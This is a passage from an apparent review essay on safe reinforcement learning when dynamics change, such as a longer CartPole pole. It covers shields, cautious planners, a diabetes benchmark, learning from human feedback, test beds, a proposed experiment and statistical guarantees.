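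At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, however, nearly every method had a catastrophe in every episode. CARL kept the pole up longer than the other methods, which earned it a higher reward, but an agent that drops the pole in every episode is not safe. The longest test pole was more than three times as long as any in pretraining, so even the worse half of the forecasts was probably too optimistic. Early falls also cut the episodes short, which left CARL with little data for correcting its model.

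Zhang and colleagues also compared the two planners with a pole of length 1.0, starting from the same moment and using identical models. The cautious planner did more to keep the pole upright and moved the cart over much more of the rail. This was the right response because, by the earlier calculation, a longer pole needs more room for a recovery. An agent trained to stay within half a metre would have moved less. CARL's designer had specified only the outcomes to avoid, and the planner used its forecasts to choose movements that avoided them.

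The extra movement also replaced one risk with another, because it took the cart closer to the ends of the rail. If there were a fragile object beside the track, a designer might still prefer the half-metre limit.

In a driving task, caution did lead to gentler behaviour. The cautious agent drove more slowly, took wider turns and sometimes reversed to finish one. Pretraining used cars between 0.05 and 0.1 wide. With the widest test car, which was 0.2 wide, only CARL with the catastrophe penalty completed the turn.

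A robot hand rotating two balls dropped them more often with the rule based only on low rewards than with the ordinary planner at every ball size, while the catastrophe penalty reduced drops at every size. On a simulated running robot with a disabled joint, the low-reward rule earned about 750 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for the ordinary planner and 1,400 with the catastrophe penalty. Caution at deployment can therefore make an agent perform worse than no caution, even after identical training.

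### A shield that assumes known dynamics

A shield can add caution to an ordinary trained policy without replacing it with a planner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed a shield for systems whose dynamics are known and deterministic. Before each action, the shield computes the state that the learned policy would lead to, then simulates a backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps. If the backup would safely bring the system into a region where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely, the learned policy acts. Otherwise the backup acts. If the system starts in a state from which the backup can recover, it therefore enters only such states.

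Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to move slowly to the right while its pole leans no more than 0.15 radians. When the pole is close to upright, the backup is a simple linear controller that provably keeps it within a certain region. Further out, a second neural network tries to bring the pole back to that region. Without this second network, the cart was just as safe but could hardly move, because the shield allowed only states that the linear controller could handle alone.

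The learned policy was trained on episodes of 200 steps and was perfectly safe in them. In episodes of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded policy stayed safe throughout. A shield can therefore correct a serious failure to generalise. But only the episode length had changed, so the shield's predictions remained exactly right. Bastani left unknown dynamics for future work.

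A longer pole would make those predictions wrong. Suppose a pole leans 0.05 radians and is falling at 1 radian per second, and the backup immediately pushes at the standard full strength. In the small-angle equations, the standard pole's lean peaks at 0.09 radians, but a pole five times as long reaches 0.27 radians, and the backup cannot push harder to prevent this. A shield that simulates the standard pole would classify this state as safe.

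### Inferring the hidden dynamics

To protect against an unfamiliar pole, the shield has to work out from recent experience how the pole responds. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the next state as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained in advance on data from varied environments and then kept fixed. The weights $b_i$ describe the agent's current environment. The agent fits them to observed transitions by least squares and refits them as more data arrive, so it adapts without retraining. The policy also receives the weights as an input, which gives it the kind of information about hidden dynamics that CartPole's four observed numbers lack.

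The shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It scores each action by its predicted distance from danger, minus a margin for prediction error. The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to estimate how large the next one might be. With a permitted failure rate of 2% and 99 past errors, the basic version of the method sets the margin to the 98th smallest error. If the environment starts to respond in unexpected ways, the errors grow and so does the margin. The shield picks at random among the best actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score.

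Suppose that the prediction error stays within the margin with probability at least $1-\delta$. The paper proves that the long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$, a number between 0 and 1, allows for steps on which the shield has no safe action to choose. With $\delta = 0.02$ the bound is 2% if a safe action always exists, and 11.8% if $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.1. The theorem does not limit $\bar\epsilon$ itself, so the guarantee is weak for a system that can get into hopeless states. The shield typically looks only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up in longer forecasts. A forecast of two steps would miss the moment when a long pole becomes unrecoverable.

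Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with varied gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia. They drew these values from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. For the tests, they used values outside that range, between 0.15 and 2.5, and added more obstacles. The full method consistently had one of the best combinations of high reward and few violations, even though the competing methods received the true values of the hidden quantities. It made episodes 5% to 45% slower to compute.

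The experiment does not isolate the effect of caution at deployment, because the underlying policy came from a constrained algorithm and the full method added a second incentive during training to avoid costly actions. Without that incentive, the shield still reduced violations, but by less.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the data used to train the functions $g_i$ cover extreme dynamics poorly. The least-squares fit can only combine those functions, so it may be unable to match how a much longer pole responds.

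### A shield for unfamiliar patients

In the diabetes benchmark, seven constrained algorithms lost about ten points of time in range on patients they had not trained on. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that works without retraining the policies. Its predictor combines several learned models of how glucose changes over time, weighted to fit the patient's recent history. The predictor's error averaged 2.8 milligrams per decilitre over two-hour forecasts.

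The shield takes the insulin doses that the policy rates highest, pairs each with every available meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair. It penalises a pair if the forecast drops below 80 or rises too high. Glucose below 70 counts as too low, so the threshold of 80 allows for an error of 10. If glucose is already below 60, the shield orders carbohydrates and blocks all insulin, whatever the forecast. Between 60 and 80 it makes no forecasts, because small errors in that range had led it to recommend carbohydrates repeatedly.

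The threshold is based on a theorem. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the forecast. If the shield requires a forecast of at least $70 + \varepsilon$, any action that passes will keep the true value at 70 or above for that period, with the same probability. For example, if a forecast stays above 80 and is at most 10 too high, the true value stays above 70. However, it is difficult to know $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ for a new patient. An average error of 2.8 is encouraging, but the theorem depends on the largest overestimate in each forecast, which can be much bigger.

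The guarantee also has gaps in practice. The shield only makes penalised actions less likely, so the policy can still choose one. Between 60 and 80, where the patient is close to danger or already in it, actions do not have to pass the test.

Every column of results except the last gives the percentage-point change in time in range for a group of patients. The last column gives the change in how much glucose fluctuates (its standard deviation as a percentage of its mean) for patients without a pump. An increase in fluctuation is bad.

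| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump | Fluctuation, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

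The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the shield raised PPO-Lagrangian to 93% and CPO to 95%. With the shield, six algorithms met both of the benchmark's safety standards in type 1 diabetes, and five did in type 2 with a pump. In type 2 without a pump, only three met both standards, and three algorithms produced larger fluctuations than without the shield. CRPO's gain of 11.8 points in that group may come from a single run, because the reported variation between runs is zero.

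The shield barely helped PCPO, whose time in range stayed between 35% and 45%. The shield mostly reorders the actions that the policy already favours, which does not help if those actions are all bad. A cruder shield, which overrides the policy according to fixed rules, sometimes did better with such weak policies.

With competent policies, the fixed rules often led to worse glucose control than no shield. They responded to high glucose with large insulin doses that pushed glucose too low, then recommended meals that raised it again. Both shields add caution at deployment, but only the predictive one learns how the patient responds. Much of its benefit therefore seems to come from knowledge of the new dynamics, which the policy lacked, and less from caution alone.

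### How much data caution needs

A shield that has just started to learn about a new environment can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot has tried an action ten times in some state without an accident. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends to 31%. After 1,000 tries without an accident, it extends only to 0.4%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields from intervals of this kind. Their shield permits only behaviour that remains safe enough under the worst probabilities in the intervals. They compared it with shields built from simple estimates in three small environments, including a version of Pac-Man. With small and moderate samples, the simple shields often missed the required level of safety, though the agent frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields met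 that level but restricted the agent more than necessary until they had plenty of data. In one version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that the algorithm couldn't construct a shield.

The samples came from a simulator with the same dynamics as the agent's environment, and the experiments used up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. If the simulator had a shorter pole than the environment, more samples would only make the shield's estimates more precise for the wrong pole length.

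The statistical test that Tangri and Calliess run before deployment avoids this problem, because its data come from the old, safe policy in the real environment. The test reweights those data to estimate the new policy's cost. If the new policy would take a recorded action with probability 0.4 and the old one took it with probability 0.2, the cost that follows counts double. These factors multiply from step to step, so a factor of 1.1 at each of 500 steps gives a combined weight of about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

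To keep the factors manageable, they suggest training the new policy to stay close to the old one. The test also caps the factors, but the cap can make the new policy look safer than it is. Large improvements therefore have to be made in small steps. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and the designer may not have one for a much longer pole. And if the old policy always makes the same choice in a given state, its data contain no evidence about other choices in that state.

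### When the policy has never met its shield

A shield can itself cause a shift when it replaces the policy's action, by taking the system to a state the policy was not trained on. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points this out for robots that learn from human demonstrations, and proposes collecting demonstrations closer to the situations that arise when a safety filter is active. In CartPole, a shield that pushes early whenever the pole leans might move the cart to parts of the track that the policy seldom visited during training.

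This is an argument for using the shield in training as well. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does so with a four-legged robot that walks to a goal between obstacles. The filter checks whether the robot could still stop without a collision, and if not, it changes the command as little as possible. During training, the learning algorithm uses the filter's exact derivative to calculate how changing the policy's command will affect the command the robot carries out.

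They then tested the robot among obstacles in unfamiliar arrangements. In one of the most altered environments, it succeeded in 61.4% of attempts. When training ignored the derivative and treated the filter as if it passed every command through unchanged, success fell to 6.2%. The filter was active in both cases, so the difference came from how the policy had learned to work with it. Including caution in training can therefore be better than leaving it out, at least when the obstacles change and the robot's dynamics do not.

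*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren et al., 2024) takes a middle course by adding a stage between the simulator and the real world, in which the robot continues to explore but a backup policy overrides its unsafe actions. The robot thus gets some practice with the backup policy before anyone depends on it. The method also gives a lower bound on how safe the robot will be in unseen environments.

### Learning about danger from imagined accidents

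Free exploration requires a place where accidents do no harm, usually a simulator. If none exists, an agent may be able to learn one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which people judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts on its own. The system learns a model of the environment from existing data and uses it to generate imagined behaviour. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. When the person is satisfied with its predictions, a planner uses both models to choose actions in the real environment.

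The system searches for four kinds of behaviour to show:

- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that an agent would exploit
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything that the person has already labelled.

In one experiment, an agent on a square map had to reach a goal in the lower left and avoid a trap in the upper right. It trained from the lower left corner, where it had little reason to go near the trap, and was tested from the upper right. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on the agent's real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

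The test favoured ReQueST because it could request labels for any position on the map, including ones the agent could not easily reach. Reddy and colleagues call that part of the set-up a sanity check. Simulated users with perfect knowledge supplied the labels. The dynamics were also the same in training and testing, and only the starting position changed.

Learning the first model can be dangerous too. Reddy and colleagues learned it from random actions, which may cause real accidents, though they note that safe demonstrations could be used instead. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) acknowledges that a good model is hard to learn from images when the dynamics are complex.

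In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world. The agent sees through a first-person camera and has to collect three apples without falling off the edge of a platform. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world as safely as they could to provide data for the model. In two further sessions totalling ten hours, the contractors judged short imagined clips by drawing a curve for each one to show how good or bad every moment was.

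The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard agent collected all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times in training. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and those in training were all mistakes by the contractors.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure. The new agent was about as safe as the first. An agent can therefore learn to avoid a danger that never appears in its data, as long as people can recognise when the agent is getting close to it. This weakens the objection that safe exploration necessarily prevents an agent from learning about danger.

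This approach requires visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They also point out that few people could provide enough safe exploration for tasks such as flying a helicopter.

ReQueST keeps people's judgements about what is bad separate from the model of what a push does. This is an advantage when the pole is longer, because a designer could keep the judgements and update only the dynamics model in the new environment, as CARL does.

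The separation is incomplete because people's judgements about near-danger also depend on the dynamics. A person who has watched only short poles might label a lean as harmless even though a longer pole could not recover from it.

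## How to test whether caution itself causes the failure

An agent trained to be safe may fail on a longer pole because of its caution, or because it has only practised with one pole length. The failure looks the same either way, so a test needs a second agent trained identically except without the safety penalty.

Results from the driving simulator *MetaDrive* (2021) show how a lack of variety in training could be mistaken for a harmful effect of caution. The simulator assembles road maps from pieces such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. In its safety task, each collision adds 1 to the cost. PPO agents trained on only a few maps had low costs on those maps and high costs on new ones, whether the penalty weight was fixed or adjusted. In the ordinary driving task, PPO and SAC agents without a separate cost signal also did far worse on new maps after training on a single one. More training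 maps narrowed the gap in both tasks, so a lack of variety is the most likely cause.

Even in this comparison, every agent is penalised for crashing, because the ordinary reward already deducts 5 points for a crash. A crash also ends the episode in the ordinary task but not in the safety task. Only the roads changed, not the way the car handles.

### The closest comparisons

Direct comparisons are scarce, and even the closest studies are incomplete. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) compares suitable agents: plain PPO, two versions with different penalties, and one with an adjusted penalty weight. To make the comparison fair, the study set the adjusted version's cost limit to the average cost of one of the penalised agents. Plain PPO succeeded more often and incurred more cost. The study tested generalisation in an unfamiliar scenario but did not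 change the physics.

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) changed the pole's length in *safe-control-gym*. They compared plain PPO, PPO trained on random pole lengths, and RAP, which trains an agent against a population of adversaries that disturb its pushes. Training on random lengths made PPO more robust. RAP performed well with noisy pushes but less well with an altered pole. Two controllers that plan with a model of the physics seemed less affected by the pole's length than the learned policies, even though one started from an inaccurate model.

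That test measured how well the agents balanced the pole, not how often they broke a safety limit. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues counted violations by plain PPO and by PPO with a safety layer, but they kept the dynamics unchanged. Counting these two agents' violations on longer poles as well would have provided almost exactly the comparison needed to test whether caution itself causes the failure.

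Some studies compare stricter agents with laxer ones. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues tested six constrained algorithms alongside the adaptive shield under unfamiliar dynamics. CPO and Saute, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, were among the strictest in training. Under the new dynamics, they still kept their safety costs low but earned little reward. In *MetaDrive*, SAC with a fixed penalty reached its destination in 80% of episodes on unseen maps, at an average cost of 3.4. With an adjusted penalty weight, it succeeded in 71%, at a cost of 1.9, which exceeded the limit of 1 it had met in training.

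These results count against the claim that caution in training makes transfer worse, because the stricter agents stayed safer. They are weak evidence, though, since an agent that achieves little may also meet little danger. The earlier result from Queeney and colleagues hints at the opposite, as their slower and less strict method was safe in more of the altered environments. Comparing CARL, the cautious planner, with its ordinary counterpart is a cleaner test, but only of caution at deployment. Mankowitz and colleagues' study of worst-case cost compared constrained agents with one another. A penalty in training might still make a policy less safe under new dynamics, but none of these experiments demonstrates it.

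### A CartPole experiment

CartPole is small enough to settle the question for at least one task. The experiment varies three things, which gives eight kinds of agent:

- the penalty is on or off
- the agent trains with one pole length or with many
- training episodes end when the pole passes 12 degrees, or continue to step 500.

With the penalty on, the agent loses one point for each step that the cart spends more than half a metre from the centre, so that step earns nothing. The penalty is deliberately mild so that the agent always does better to save the pole and return to the central band than to let the pole fall, which also earns nothing. If a penalised agent still drops a long pole that it could have saved, the cause must be what it learned, because its objective does not favour the fall.

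Every episode starts with the cart at rest in the centre and the pole motionless at a random lean of up to 0.2 radians, because CartPole's usual starts are too gentle for the agent to need much room. Half of the agents train with only the one-metre pole, and the others train with poles from 1 to 3 metres long. The researcher then tests them all on poles from 0.5 to 5 metres long, and every test episode ends if the pole's lean reaches 12 degrees. The researcher plots the return, the share of episodes in which the pole falls, and the number of steps outside the band against pole length, because an average over all lengths would hide the length at which failure begins.

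The earlier equations give a standard for comparing the curves. With poles up to about 2.1 metres long, a perfect controller that never left the half-metre band could recover from every start. With a five-metre pole, it would fail from about half of them. A perfect controller that used the whole track would never fail at any of these lengths.

If the penalised agents had learned a wrong limit, the cart would brake near the half-metre mark while a long pole fell. Those trained on one pole length would start to drop poles at a length of about 2.1 metres, or less if they were clumsy, while agents trained without the penalty would keep more of them up. The researcher can check this by retraining the agents with a band of one metre, after which the falls should begin at about 4.1 metres. A general lack of skill with long poles would probably not produce that change.

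If the penalised agent fails because it lacks experience, its falls would follow combinations of lean and speed that it rarely met in training. Letting training episodes continue past 12 degrees should help. By the earlier formula, a cart with the whole track available can recover a standard pole that leans 20 degrees, so the agent would get practice at large recoveries. A more precise test is to start the penalised agent's training episodes from states that the plain agent visited, which makes their experience more similar while their objectives still differ. If the penalised agent then copes as well as the plain one, the penalty caused the failure by limiting the agent's experience.

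**No margin.** Testing this explanation requires an extra version of the task, because CartPole's reward gives the agent no reason to go near the limit. With a small bonus for distance from the centre, a penalised agent would keep the cart just inside the half-metre mark. If it left no margin, the cost would then rise with the first small increase in pole length, while the pole stayed up. Training with a narrower band should bring the cost back down.

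If caution is harmless, penalised and plain agents would fall equally often at every length, and training with many lengths would help both.

The comparison is fair only if the agents have learned the original task equally well. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), a version of PPO with a limit on risk earned more than plain PPO during undisturbed training on all five tasks. If such an agent later copes better with new dynamics, the reason may just be that it was better trained. The researcher should compare only agents that keep the one-metre pole up for at least 475 steps on average, and train the slower ones for longer. Longer training also gives those agents more experience, so she should also report a comparison at equal training time.

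The experiment also needs many training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about as much as in the CartPole tests by Packer and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points requires about 23 runs of each kind of agent. Many of the studies above used three or five. More test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs, because a thousand episodes with one trained agent show only how that agent performs. Eight kinds of agent would need 184 runs, which is feasible for a task that needs as little compute as CartPole.

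### Measurements that mislead

A score averaged only over the steps an agent survives can reward early failure. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) used such a score, with a limit of 250 steps, to compare five kinds of agent on a cart and pole. When a strong, lasting force disturbed the agents' pushes, SAC scored slightly higher than the others because it failed quickly.

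Average error per step can favour an agent that fails early. Suppose one agent drops the pole after 10 steps with an average error of 0.5, while another survives all 250 steps with an average error of 0.6 because it was slow to settle. The agent that dropped the pole gets the better score. Safety costs can also favour an agent that fails at its task. In *MetaDrive*, the agent with the lowest collision cost was trained to imitate human drivers and reached its destination in 1% of episodes.

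A faulty implementation can also be mistaken for a failure caused by caution. One of Glossop's agents, PPO with a safety layer, failed even without any disturbance. The pole's angle and the cart's position both had limits, but the layer could enforce only one at a time, so the agent broke one limit while the layer was correcting for the other. Glossop left this agent out of the remaining tests, so none of the agents tested under disturbances had explicit safety limits. In tests by Yuan and colleagues using the same software, PPO with a safety layer eventually kept to its constraints about as well as the model-based controllers. The failure is therefore evidence about one configuration, not safety layers in general.

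Agents trained for robustness are not always robust. Glossop tested RAP and RARL, a similar method with a single adversary. Neither was clearly better than plain PPO when random forces acted on the pole. PPO was the most robust against sudden, lasting forces, but RARL did best when the agents' own pushes were noisy. Training with random noise rarely helped, and more of this training made the results worse. None of these tests changed the pole's length.

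Packer and colleagues also found that plain algorithms generalised better overall than two specialised methods, one of them the risk-averse EPOpt. But *RobustRLlib* (2026) more recently compared 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms under 220 altered conditions and found that the robust ones scored higher on average at every level of change, although both groups got worse as the changes grew. Some of this advantage came from the strength of the algorithms that the robust methods were built on, so a fair test compares each robust method with its own base algorithm.

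If the penalty rarely applies in training, comparing cautious agents with plain ones can't show the effect of caution. In one test in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a single small constraint, plain PPO and two constrained algorithms had almost the same cost. For the CartPole experiment, the researcher should first check that plain agents often leave the half-metre band with the short pole. If they don't, she needs a narrower band. The tasks that Queeney and colleagues used have a setting that makes violations more or less likely.

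Researchers also use "generalisation" for much smaller changes than a new pole. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) evaluated generalisation by training agents with one random seed and testing them with ten others. A new seed changes the chance events in an episode but not the physics. The paper's algorithm, FOCOPS, beat the other constrained algorithms there on every robot but one. But in the diabetes benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, where the patient's response to insulin changed, FOCOPS had the largest drop of all eight algorithms.

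Finally, a measure can exclude the result the researcher is looking for. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares each safe algorithm with an unconstrained SAC agent and scores it by how much it lowers the cost relative to the reward it gives up. This score would be a useful summary at each pole length, but it treats any algorithm with a higher cost than the unconstrained agent as invalid. If a penalised agent had a higher cost than the unconstrained one on a long pole, that would be the clearest sign that caution had done harm.

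### What existing test beds vary

| Test bed | What it can change | How it measures safety |
|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | Masses, pole length, starting state, noise, outside forces | Limits on states and actions |
| Real-World RL Suite | Masses and similar properties, starting state, noise | Limits on states |
| Safety Gym | Starting state | Cost for running into obstacles |
| SafeLife | Layout of the level | Side effects on the surroundings |

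The first three rows largely follow a survey by Yuan and colleagues. Their suite is the closest fit for the experiment because it includes a cart and pole, limits on what the agent may do, and an adjustable pole length. It also has two simplified drones. Queeney and Benosman used the swing-up version of CartPole from the Real-World RL Suite.

Safety Gym has suitable agents for this test but does not vary the physics. Its three robots must reach goals, press buttons or push objects without running into clutter. OpenAI released it with results for PPO and TRPO, with and without an adjusted penalty, and suggested using it next to study safe transfer and distributional shift. Researchers have since adapted its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), to study these problems. For example, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues varied its physics to test their adaptive shield.

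SafeLife, introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), measures a different kind of safety, namely how well an agent avoids side effects. The agent moves through generated levels full of patterns of living cells, which grow or die by simple rules. It earns reward for tasks such as removing certain patterns, and should leave the others undisturbed. Because a small disturbance can spread long after the agent has gone, SafeLife keeps running the level after the episode and averages its state over that period to measure the side effects, according to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020). During training, it can also penalise the agent's impact at each step.

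Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports that small weights on this penalty made little difference in the pattern-removal task. Above a weight of about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects dropped to nearly zero only after that. The agent was not both useful and safe at any weight in between.

A harder task required the agent to create patterns. The overall score was

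$$75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1 - \tfrac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero, and every trained agent scored below zero. In a navigation task, larger penalties reduced side effects, but no agent reliably learned to walk through sturdy patterns and avoid fragile ones.

SafeLife tests agents on new levels, but the rules by which cells live and die stay the same, so it does not test changed dynamics. It does show that comparing agents only with and without a penalty is too crude. The CartPole researcher should try a range of penalty weights and include an agent that does nothing. If the weight is too high, an agent may give up on balancing the pole, and its failure with a longer pole would then not be evidence about transfer.

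### Guarantees for environments nobody has tested

An experiment of this kind can explain a failure, but an engineer also needs to know how often to expect one. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with a statistical guarantee that covers new environments from the same distribution as the training environments. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability and works for several definitions of safety.

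Suppose a factory makes poles of random lengths, and an engineer tests a finished policy on 100 of them that were not used in training. The policy balances them all. If it failed on 3% of the factory's poles, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the policy fails on at most 3% of the factory's poles.

The calculation works only because each tested pole was as likely to be bad as the next pole from the factory. If the factory makes poles between 0.5 and 1.5 metres long, the 100 successes are no evidence about a 5-metre pole.

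A change in the mix of lengths is easier to handle. If no length becomes more than $M$ times as common as before, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most $M$. With $M = 4$, a 3% limit becomes 12%. No finite $M$ is large enough for a length that the factory never made. Risk-averse training in a single simulator has the same limitation.

The simple calculation also assumes that the engineer knows for certain whether the policy can handle each tested pole, but she can run only a limited number of episodes with each. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for both sources of error. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of performance in each sampled environment, then uses those estimates to bound performance in new ones. The bound holds whatever the distribution's shape, provided the new environments come from the same distribution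 as the sampled ones. An engineer who wants a guarantee for five-metre poles must therefore include them in her sample.
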